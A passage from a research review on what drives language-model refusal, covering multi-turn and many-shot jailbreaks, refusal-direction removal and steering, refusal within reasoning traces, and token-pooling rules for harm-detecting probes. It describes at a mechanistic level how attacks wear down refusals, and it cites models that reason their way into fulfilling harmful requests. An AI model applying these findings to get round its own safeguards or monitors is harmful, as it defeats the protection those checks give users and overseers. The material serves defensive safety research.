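A safety system needs more than access to the whole conversation. Guo and colleagues had separate classifiers read the full history before each answer and warn the model if they found harm. The most effective classifier cut Llama's harm score from 86% to 30%, but raised refusals in harmless conversations from 9% to 55%. A small monitor they trained on whole conversations cut the harm score to 10% and raised those refusals only to 12%. The conversations therefore contain enough evidence to tell most harmful aims from harmless ones, and Llama can act on a warning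 when it gets one.

The network's activations also contain some of this evidence. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used three automated methods to produce conversations that move towards a harmful aim, and compared these with harmless dialogues. They computed a harm direction in the usual way at the last token of the user's message, then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful conversation scored higher along it than a randomly chosen harmless one.

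The harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart in later turns, most clearly in the middle and late layers and for two of the three methods. They were easiest to tell apart when the model had the whole conversation and generally harder when the researchers left only the current message, so part of the signal must come from the earlier turns.

Separation also tended to fall when Husieva and Alvarez merged the turns into one long message. Merging removes no content, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the model has less evidence. They also point out that later messages may be more explicit, which would make harm easier to read without any accumulation. Their analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show that the models use this signal.

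An earlier study seems to find the opposite. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five conversations in which two versions of Llama-3-8B eventually gave a harmful answer. They kept the answer's text fixed and varied how many turns came before it. The more turns they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens their probe classified as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn.

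The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's answer, while Husieva and Alvarez looked at the end of the user's message. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used a probe with a fixed threshold, trained on single requests and their answers. For example, if harmless conversations score between 0 and 1, the threshold is 3, and the history lowers a harmful conversation's score from 5 to 2, the probe will classify that conversation as harmless even though it still scores higher than all the harmless ones. Husieva and Alvarez also found that directions computed from single requests separated conversations less consistently than directions computed from conversations.

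### Why readable harm need not lead to refusal

A probe can find any difference between harmful and harmless inputs, whether or not the network uses it to refuse. Suppose that harm moves the residual stream by a distance a along one direction, and the model refuses when the projection onto the refusal direction passes a threshold τ. With c for the cosine similarity between the two directions, harm adds

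a · c

to that projection. If a is 10, c is 0.1 and τ is 3, harm contributes only 1 and the model answers. A probe along the harm direction would still separate the two kinds of input perfectly.

Husieva and Alvarez found that their harm direction was only weakly similar to the direction that separates successful attempts from failed ones, which they treat as a stand-in for refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers. Later layers can still turn a harm signal into a refusal signal, as they did in Sarvam-30B, but this can fail. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. Even when harmful intent was detectable in earlier layers, running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the answer was safe.

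The same gap appears in behaviour. Zhou and colleagues showed models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed. With written reasoning, the models said to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of the harmless twins. As agents, they still carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, and in more than 80% of those cases they had said to stop when asked. How often this happens depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that open-weight models correctly identified a harm and still gave guidance for it at rates ranging from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance.

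Asking a model a direct question may prompt a judgement it would not otherwise make. Zhou and colleagues tested this by interrupting DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final click and asking whether the action should go ahead. Harmful confirmations fell by only 5 points without written reasoning and 12 points with it. The model said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the current page, but in 2% to 14% when it had read that fact earlier in an email. It was mostly no longer using the fact from the email by the time it acted.

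The location of a warning also affects whether the model complies. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without written reasoning carried out 58% of the harmful actions when the sentence with both facts was in the colleague's email, but 14% when the user's instruction quoted that sentence from the colleague. An additive rule could account for this by giving more weight to cues in the instruction.

This weakness also appears when no harm is involved. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits in 47 of the conflicts with ordinary ones, such as a maximum price for a booking. When the limit was shown only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the ordinary limits 100% of the time without written reasoning and 93% with it, compared with 82% and 53% for the safety limits. Some apparent failures to refuse inferred harm are therefore part of a more general failure to act on facts the model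 has read.

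## Repeated examples as evidence against refusing

Some of the text around a request can make a model less likely to refuse it. A language model continues the text it is given, and the earlier turns of a conversation are evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. If a transcript shows an assistant behaving badly turn after turn, the most likely next turn is one in which it behaves badly again. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model adapts to examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

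Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that models become more likely to show an undesirable behaviour as the prompt includes more examples of it. This increase follows a power law up to hundreds of examples.

### How training changes the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the undesirable answer, which is −log p if the answer has probability p. A lower NLL means a more likely answer. With n examples in the prompt,

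NLL(n) ≈ C · n^(−α)

log NLL(n) ≈ log C − α · log n

On logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. Its intercept, log C, shows how unlikely the answer is to begin with, and its slope, −α, shows how much additional examples matter.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried two mitigations. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 training examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and long runs of bad behaviour that end in a proper answer. They also tested removing speaker markers from user-supplied text, so that the examples no longer look like the model's own earlier turns. The table shows how many of 100 final answers a judge model rated as appropriate.

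| Behaviour in the examples | No examples | 4 examples | 48 examples | 48 examples, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 98 | 58 | 4 | 100 |
| Answering harmful questions, first set | 95 | 96 | 56 | 98 |
| Answering harmful questions, second set | 99 | 94 | 71 | 99 |

Without fine-tuning, removing the markers brought both sets of harmful questions back to at least 99 appropriate answers at 48 examples. For insults, it raised the number only from 4 to 27.

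Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, from −0.013 to 0.001 for insults. Anil and colleagues had found that mitigations changed the intercept but not the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference partly to their training data, which included examples with and without the usual markers.

In the additive threshold rule, changing the intercept is roughly like moving the threshold, and flattening the slope is roughly like giving each example less weight. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and no fewer of the harmful ones, so the training did more than make refusal easier to trigger.

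The insults also show diminishing returns. The first four examples lowered the log-odds of an appropriate answer by about 3.6, and the next 44 lowered them by only 3.5. The first set of harmful questions doesn't follow this pattern, since four examples made no measurable difference. These log-odds are rough because some cells have only a few inappropriate answers.

### From examples to log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain such curves as belief updating. Suppose the assistant in the transcript either has a certain persona, c, or doesn't, c′. After the model reads a set of examples E, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the persona:

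p(c | E) / p(c′ | E) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(E | c) / p(E | c′)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before any examples. The second is the strength of the evidence, meaning how much more likely the examples are if the assistant has the persona. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the persona = prior log-odds + evidence from the examples

If every example added the same amount, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Bigelow and colleagues use the power law to build in diminishing returns. In effect, the nth example adds A · n^(−α), and the total is approximately

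A · (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α)) ≈ [A / (1 − α)] · N^(1−α) = γ · N^(1−α)

where γ stands for A / (1 − α).

Steering enters as a change to the prior. Suppose the model's belief in the persona is a linear function of the residual stream x, so that the log-odds are w · x + k. Adding m times a persona direction d to x then changes the log-odds by m(w · d), whatever the prompt contains. With a for w · d and b for the prior log-odds, the full model is

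log-odds = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α)

A logistic function turns the log-odds into a probability, as in the additive threshold rule, with −b as the threshold.

In this illustration, the prior log-odds are −6 and the evidence is the square root of the number of examples (γ = 1 and α = 0.5). The last two columns add steering worth 2 in log-odds.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability with steering |
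|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | +2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | +2 | 0.88 | +4 | 0.98 |

Without steering, the probability barely moves at first and then climbs from 0.12 to 0.88 between 16 and 64 examples. It passes one half when the log-odds reach zero, at

N* = [−(b + a · m) / γ]^(1 / (1−α))

which is 36 examples without steering and 16 with it.

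Steering adds exactly 2 to the log-odds in every row. But it raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples, 38 points with 16 and 10 points with 64. So effects that add in log-odds can look like an interaction in the probabilities, as with two harm cues.

### The test on persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model with yes-or-no questions about whether the assistant would make a given statement. The statements came from five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona by always giving the same answer.

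Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples. They repeated this at different steering strengths, which gave 725 averages for each persona and model. The formula has to fit all 725 averages with only four parameters, a, b, γ and α.

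In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the probability passed one half, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, but the formula fitted it equally well.

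The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it. They had not left out any numbers of examples or any personas, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the formula predicts for new ones. Many of the probabilities were also close to 1, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A stricter test of additivity would add a term for the interaction between steering and examples and check whether it improved the predictions.

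The formula works only within a limited range of steering. Beyond that range, the probability drifted towards one half even with many examples, as if the output were random. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini. Like other pooled curves, the formula also describes averages, so it can't show how abruptly the model switches for any one set of examples.

### Other curves fit about as well

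The shape of the curve is weak evidence for belief updating. The derivation uses a power law to set the exponent, but the resulting curve is not a power law. In the worked example without steering, the NLL of the persona's answer is 2.13 at 16 examples and 0.69 at 36. A power law through those two points would give 0.31 at 64 examples, but the formula gives 0.13.

Differences of this size are hard to detect in real data. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four kinds of curve to seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included reasoning, personas and harmful requests. The average error was between 0.160 and 0.168 for all four curves, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

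Their own Bayesian curve also adds up evidence in log-odds, but without diminishing returns. If an example has probability P₁ under the behaviour it shows and P₂ under the alternative, then

log-odds = prior log-odds + K · n · log(P₁ / P₂)

where K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The tenth example counts as much as the first here, whereas in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues it counts for less. Both curves are additive, so the choice between them matters for how much weight an example gets but not for whether the effects add up.

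Arora and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples both versions assigned it an equally high probability. This matches Anil and colleagues' finding that mitigations change only the intercept. Ackerman and Panickssery measured flatter slopes, which suggests that ordinary safety training rarely teaches a model to discount such examples but that training on long prompts can.

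### From personas to refusal

The persona study supports an additive threshold rule for refusal only by analogy. It measured agreement with statements, and a model can agree with a callous statement without helping anyone do harm. It also forced a choice between "yes" and "no", which may suppress refusal, as lettered options can.

The examples were also very alike, each pairing a statement from the same collection with the persona's answer, so the study shows little about how a model combines a violent word, a suspicious purpose and a harmless document. Agreement kept rising with more examples, which counts against the simplest alternatives, a maximum or a mean, because neither would change as more such similar examples were added. A mean could still fit if it included other text. For example, if the model's default behaviour counts as k opposing examples, the persona's share after N examples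 is N / (N + k), which rises with N.

Harmful requests provide more direct evidence. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the final-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples of an assistant answering such requests. With more examples, the activations moved step by step from the harmful side to the harmless side of a map built from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. This looks like evidence accumulating, but the map has only two dimensions and doesn't show how much each step changed the log-odds of refusal.

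Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the examples to fine-tuning, with each one acting like a small training update. Their formula for the total shift is

ΔZ ≈ −(η / N) · (g₁ + … + g_N)

where gᵢ is the effect of example i on the activations and η is a step size. Because the sum is divided by N, this is an average. If the examples are alike and η is fixed, the formula predicts the same shift for 16 examples as for one, which is not what the researchers observed. A sum would fit their data better.

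The effect of more examples is also hard to separate from the effect of a longer context. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that context length mattered more for harmful answers than whether the examples were harmful. Length alone probably doesn't explain the persona results, because it gives the model no reason to prefer the persona's answer. But it is a plausible explanation for changes in refusal, since long harmless contexts can also change refusal rates.

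A single earlier turn doesn't always have the effect that belief updating would suggest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared borderline requests at the start of a conversation with the same requests after one earlier exchange. Compliance fell in all nine models after the assistant answered a harmless request, although that answer should, if anything, make the assistant seem more willing to help. After the assistant refused an unrelated request, compliance fell in seven models, as expected, but rose in the two largest Claude Opus models. The harmless request was on a related subject and the refused one was not, so a change of subject may explain part of the difference between the two conditions.

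### The same text as an example or as a document

If examples matter because they are evidence about the speaker, the same text should have less effect when someone else wrote it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing a model eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asking it unrelated questions and counting misaligned answers, such as harmful advice on a different subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice was presented as documents, and 30 to 32 percentage points more often when it was presented as an assistant's earlier answers.

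The researchers then varied the advice and its framing separately. The table shows the results for financial advice.

| Advice in the prompt | Framed as reference material | Framed as behaviour to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0% | 54.3% |
| Safe, same length | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that harmful content and an invitation to continue it are both necessary. Neither factor has any visible effect alone, which fits the composition rule, but a sum of the two effects could produce almost the same table. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −12 and each factor adds 6. The probability is then about 0.25% with one factor and 50% with both. Each cell contains only 70 answers, so a rate of 0.25% would usually show up as zero.

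The source of the text matters more in some models than in others. When told to continue the pattern of financial advice, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35% of the time if the advice came from earlier assistant turns and 1% if it came from a software tool. Gemini responded similarly to both sources, but a system message that labelled the advice as untrusted evidence reduced its rate from 40–56% to zero. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect of framing.

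More examples did not always have more effect. Gemini's rate of misaligned answers was about 40% with two to eight examples of financial advice but only 8% with 64, and refusals became more common. The belief-updating formula can't produce this decline, because its evidence term only grows. The decline may occur because harmful examples are also harm cues, so a long run of them makes the prompt look more dangerous as well as making the assistant seem more reckless. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the content of the later examples or the length of the prompt could also be responsible.

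### Why the order of examples matters

The formulas from Arora and colleagues and from Bigelow and colleagues depend on the number of examples but not their order. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of order by adding one refusal example to a prompt with 32 examples of harmful answers. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then gave a harmful answer, and the change in log-odds calculated from those rates.

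| Position of the refusal example | Harmful answers | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | – |
| Start | 58.0% | −0.2 |
| Middle | 42.5% | −0.9 |
| End | 4.2% | −3.7 |

One refusal at the end of the prompt outweighed all 32 opposing examples, and still did when there were up to 256. Over-refusal on XSTest barely rose, from 9.0% to 9.2%, so the model wasn't simply refusing everything.

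Chen and colleagues describe the added example as pulling the representation of the harmful request back to where it was. That can't be literally true when the example comes last, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The example must act on the positions after it, where the answer begins.

Apart from distance, the final position differs from the other two because the refusal example comes after the user's request, so the model may continue from the refusal it has just read instead of returning to the request. If the example's weight accounts for the whole difference, an additive rule would have to count the same refusal about sixteen times as heavily at the end of the prompt as at the start.

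## Refusal decisions made during written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. Each sentence of the trace goes back into the network as input, so the model's own text becomes part of the evidence for or against refusing. A model that answers at once must decide by the end of the prompt, but a reasoning model could also decide partway through the trace or just before the answer.

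The model draws its trace at random, so the refusal rate for a prompt is an average over possible traces:

P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) · P(refusal | prompt, trace)

A 40% refusal rate could mean that every reasoning trace has a 40% chance of ending in refusal, or that 40% of traces always end in refusal and the rest never do.

### Many answers from one trace

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) separated these two cases in four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation, or imitating a larger model's reasoning traces. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned by trial and error with rewards, and its training included reasoning about a written safety policy.

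The researchers used 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, with five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. A judge model scored each answer:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is either 0 or 1 and the other two range from 0 to 1, so a refusal scores 0 and a detailed harmful answer scores 1. The table compares the standard deviation of these scores across all answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across answers that share a trace.

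| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one trace | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of the fall would occur even if the trace had no influence, because five answers show less spread on average than 25. If every score is 0 or 1, the expected fall is 12% for a prompt that the model refuses half the time and 38% for one that it refuses a tenth of the time. It reaches 59% when one answer in 25 differs from the rest. The averages for the three distilled models are therefore weak evidence that the trace has an influence, but the fall for GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

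Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one prompt, R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered ten times from each of five reasoning traces. It refused every time from three of the traces and complied every time from the other two. This pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, so for prompts like this one, the trace determines whether the model refuses.

### When the opening sentence decides

To find where in the trace this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts for each of two models. They cut each trace after its first sentence, its second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcomes often stopped varying after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, they settled more gradually. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the contrast may not come from distillation.

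The researchers then gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B different opening sentences for the same prompt and sampled 15 continuations of each. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model, the averages for the same two openings were 1.00 and 0.13.

In the paper's examples for six prompts, every opening that described a user or another person making the request had an average score of 0.11 or lower in the first model and 0.15 or lower in the second. Other openings led to anything from consistent refusal to nearly full compliance. The harmful topic was much the same across the openings, so the models seem to respond to how the sentence relates the request to the speaker. This fits the composition rule better than it fits a count of alarming words.

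### The trace and the refusal direction as separate sources

Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed a refusal direction from the activations, as Arditi and colleagues had done in models that answer at once. They computed one version of the direction from the end of the prompt and another from the trace. On 24 prompts that all four models had refused, removal raised the average score to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and the version. It also typically lowered the models' performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found little loss of performance.

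The damage partly explains the weaker effect. Removing the end-of-prompt direction raised the share of traces that GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish from 2% to 40%, and each unfinished trace was scored 0. The effect was also stronger on the full test set of 487 prompts, where the share of prompts with an average score below 0.4 fell from 30–93% to at most 10%.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how the direction and the trace work together. They steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests it had refused. In some conditions the model kept its original trace, and in others it used one it had written under steering. The table shows how often it complied.

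| | Original trace | Trace written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering during the answer | 0% | 48% |
| Steering during the answer | 39% | 94% |

With steering, the model complied 70% of the time when it had no reasoning trace and 39% of the time when it had the original trace, so the original trace must have supported refusal.

These four conditions make it possible to test how the two influences interact, which is rarely done for single harm cues. With both influences, compliance reached 94%, compared with the roughly 48% expected if only the stronger one counted. Adding the two influences can explain this result. In log-odds, they add up exactly if the true compliance rate without either is 3.6%. The observed 0% doesn't rule that out, because the researchers had selected requests that the model refused. The comparison is approximate because steering worked better in some layers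 than in others, and the four rates may not come from the same layer.

### A sharp fall just before the answer

A model can also show signs of refusing through most of its reasoning and then comply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the last layer and applied it at every token. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens. These are mostly the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, the counterpart of the boundary tokens in other chat models. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

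Attention heads are a plausible cause, since they bring information about the request to these fixed tokens. Yin and colleagues passed each head's output through the probe on its own:

contribution of a head = w · (what the head adds to the residual stream) + b

where w and b are the probe's weights and bias. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Disabling the top 3% brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Before any change, two of the distilled models had given harmful answers to between 19% and 38% of the prompts on the two benchmarks.

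This shows that the heads affect whether the models refuse, but not that they specifically suppress justified refusals. The researchers did not test whether disabling the heads also made the models refuse harmless requests, as a lower threshold for refusal would.

The probe's score before the drop is also hard to interpret. The researchers trained the probe on refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harm instead of an intention to refuse. They also trained it only at the final token, then used it at all the others. The high score during the reasoning may therefore mean that the model recognises the harm but has not decided to refuse.

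*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small medical study, supports the same conclusion. It put a model's internal states into words as the model handled 20 unsafe clinical requests, refusing 14 and complying with six. Safety concerns appeared in these descriptions while the model was reading the request, including in the six cases where it complied. Language about refusing appeared at that stage in only 5 of the 14 refused cases, but in all 14 once the model was writing. It never appeared in the other six. This suggests that a model can comply with an unsafe request without ever having decided to refuse it.

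### Heads that attend to an empty reasoning span

Some models let the user switch reasoning off, which leaves an empty span where the trace would be. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The table shows how often their answers to harmful requests were harmful.

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
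| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% |

In Qwen3-4B with reasoning off, Yan and colleagues found that probes could tell refused requests from answered ones at the empty span. With reasoning on, the two groups overlapped when they averaged over the tokens of the reasoning trace. They then looked for attention heads that focus on the empty span just before the answer. One head in layer 10 attended mainly to that span when reasoning was off, but when reasoning was on it attended mainly to the template word that introduces the assistant.

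Removing these heads lowered the probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did, so they seem to support refusal. They were mostly in the lower layers, while the suppressing heads that Yin and colleagues found were deeper. But the experiment measured an internal score, not how often the model refused. When no reasoning comes between the request and the answer, the empty span could work like another boundary token, where the network forms its decision.

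Reasoning makes some models less safe, but not all. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that it made Qwen3-8B and two other models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless prompts, but made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. More reasoning effort had also helped GPT-OSS models infer unstated purposes.

### How early the outcome is predictable

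Ri and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse or answer from its internal activations at the first token of the reasoning trace. In four models, the probe ranked a random refused prompt above a random answered one 84% to 95% of the time. The text of the first token was almost no help, since a model tends to start its traces the same way whether it later refuses or answers. The predictive signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, before any visible reasoning.

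The trace could still decide the outcome for some prompts. Suppose the prompt determines the outcome in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% the outcome depends on the trace, with refusal and compliance equally likely. A perfect reading of the prompt would then predict 90% of outcomes correctly, because it would get the first 80% right and half of the remaining 20% right by chance.

The researchers also cut traces at different points and sampled eight answers from each. They measured the remaining uncertainty as 4q(1 − q), where q is the refusal rate after a cut. This value is 1 when q is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. After a fifth of the trace, the average uncertainty was already below 0.2, about the value for a refusal rate of 5% or 95%.

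Some traces seem to switch between refusing and complying, with a sentence that leans towards one followed by a sentence that leans towards the other. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer. However, about three quarters of all the switches came when the refusal rate was already at most 5% or at least 95%. Changes are hard to see in rates that close to 0% or 100%, so the result doesn't show that later sentences have no effect.

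Ri and colleagues found that refused and answered cases were furthest apart inside the network at the start and end of the trace and closer together in between. This pattern can occur alongside a late fall in the refusal signal. If every harmful request scores high on harm during the reasoning, and the score then drops only for requests the model will answer, the gap between the two groups widens at the end.

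In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal signal in three distilled models, using directions taken from related chat models that don't write out their reasoning. The signal was similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request, but it dropped sharply in the distilled models at the first token they wrote. Forcing a single safety-related word at that position reduced harmful answers from 49% to 20% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 37% to 4% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Eight-token openings did no better, so the effect doesn't simply grow with the amount of safety wording at the start.

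R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the first-token drop on harmless requests too, so the drop is not specific to harmful ones. The two studies of sudden falls use different measures. Yin and colleagues use a probe from the last layer at the end of the trace, while Yang, Yu and colleagues average over all layers, using directions from another model. The two studies' results don't show that the refusal signal has only one weak point.

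Developers can also train a model to decide whether to refuse before it reasons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, did this with six models, using a safer model's decisions as a training signal. The share of harmful answers on one benchmark of plain harmful requests fell from 26–67% to 3–7%.

### Running average, early commitment or late override

A model might average the evidence over its whole reasoning trace, commit to an outcome near the start, or let something near the end override what came before. Moving one sentence that favours refusal, while keeping the rest of the trace the same, would have a different effect in each case.

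| Account | Sentence moved to the start | Sentence moved to the end | Harmless reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | No change | No change | Refusal becomes less likely |
| Early commitment | Stronger effect | Weaker effect | Little change if added after the opening |
| Late override | Weaker effect | Stronger effect, unless the closing tokens override it | Little change if the end stays the same |

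Zhao, Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that the refusal signal weakens as harmless reasoning before the answer gets longer. This finding, which Yang, Meier and colleagues cite, is the best evidence for a running average. The opening-sentence results fit early commitment, and the fall at the closing tokens fits a late override. An override could also occur in the written reasoning itself. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that recognize a request as harmful and then produce arguments for fulfilling it, which they go on to do.

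The opening-sentence experiments can't rule out that the decision depends on an average over all the sentences in the trace, because the model wrote new later sentences each time. Suppose a trace has ten sentences, each worth +1 for refusal or −1 for compliance, and their average determines the decision. Changing the first sentence from −1 to +1 raises the average by 0.2 if the other nine stay fixed. But if each later sentence agrees with the first 90% of the time, the same change raises the expected average from −0.82 to +0.82, about eight times as much. The first sentence then appears to settle the outcome, even though it has the same weight in the average as every other sentence.

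None of these studies tested the same sentence at different positions in an otherwise fixed trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues came closest by placing a learned safety token at the start of either the prompt or the trace. The table shows the rate of harmful answers.

| Position of the token | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No token | 37% | 49% |
| Start of the prompt | 42% | 65% |
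| Start of the trace | 2% | 5% |

Position matters, but the researchers trained a separate token for each of the two places, and neither was in the middle or at the end of the trace. The token at the start of the trace also raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 5% to 12% in the Llama model and from 13% to 37% in the Qwen model.

Ri and colleagues tested three published methods that insert a safety reminder into the model's written reasoning at the start, at regular intervals, or when the model seems about to settle on an outcome. In Qwen3-8B, harmful answers fell by 19 points with the reminder at the start, 6 points with the well-timed one, and not at all with the regular ones. The reminder at the start also worked best in two of the other three models, though by small margins. These results are what we would expect if models commit early to refusing or complying. The comparison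 is rough, however, because the methods use different wording, and in all four models the reminder at the start led to more refusals of harmless prompts than the regular ones did.

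## Detectors that must choose how to pool token scores

The designers of a harm detector choose how it combines signs of harm, whereas researchers have to infer how a language model does so. Many of these detectors are probes that read the activations a model already computes, so they need far less compute than a second language model. A probe scores every token, then pools the scores into one number for the whole text. Researchers can measure which errors each pooling rule produces.

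### Six pooling rules

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six rules for pooling token scores. The score of token t is sₜ = w · xₜ, where xₜ is the residual stream at that token and w is the probe's learned weights. Mean pooling averages the n scores, and maximum pooling takes the highest. The other four work as follows.

- Last-token pooling uses only sₙ.
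- Softmax pooling takes a weighted sum, a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, in which high scores get more weight: aₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / [exp(s₁/φ) + … + exp(sₙ/φ)]. The result is close to the mean when φ is large and close to the maximum when φ is small.
- Attention pooling also takes a weighted sum, but a second learned vector q sets the weights: aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / [exp(q · x₁) + … + exp(q · xₙ)]. A token can therefore count for a lot without scoring high for harm.
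- Rolling-window pooling averages the scores of m neighbouring tokens, slides this window along the text, and keeps the highest average: max over t of (sₜ + … + sₜ₊ₘ₋₁) / m.

Suppose a text has eight tokens, and the third scores 6 while the rest score 0. The mean is 6/8, or 0.75, and the maximum is 6. The highest average over a window of three tokens is 6/3, or 2. The table compares this text with one in which three neighbouring tokens score 3 each, and with a longer version of the first text. Softmax pooling uses φ = 1.

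| Rule | One token scores 6 | Three neighbours score 3 | One token scores 6, plus 92 more tokens that score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| Maximum | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Softmax | 5.90 | 2.77 | 4.82 |
| Rolling window of three | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Maximum and softmax pooling give the single alarming word a higher harm score than the alarming phrase, while the other two rules score the phrase higher. A rolling window adds up evidence within a short span and takes the maximum across spans, so it combines two of the candidate rules for refusal. Like the maximum, it is unaffected by added harmless text.

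### Short attacks in very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the largest test of these differences in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained nearly all of the probes only on short prompts. For the long tests, they placed harmful or harmless requests next to large amounts of public code. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

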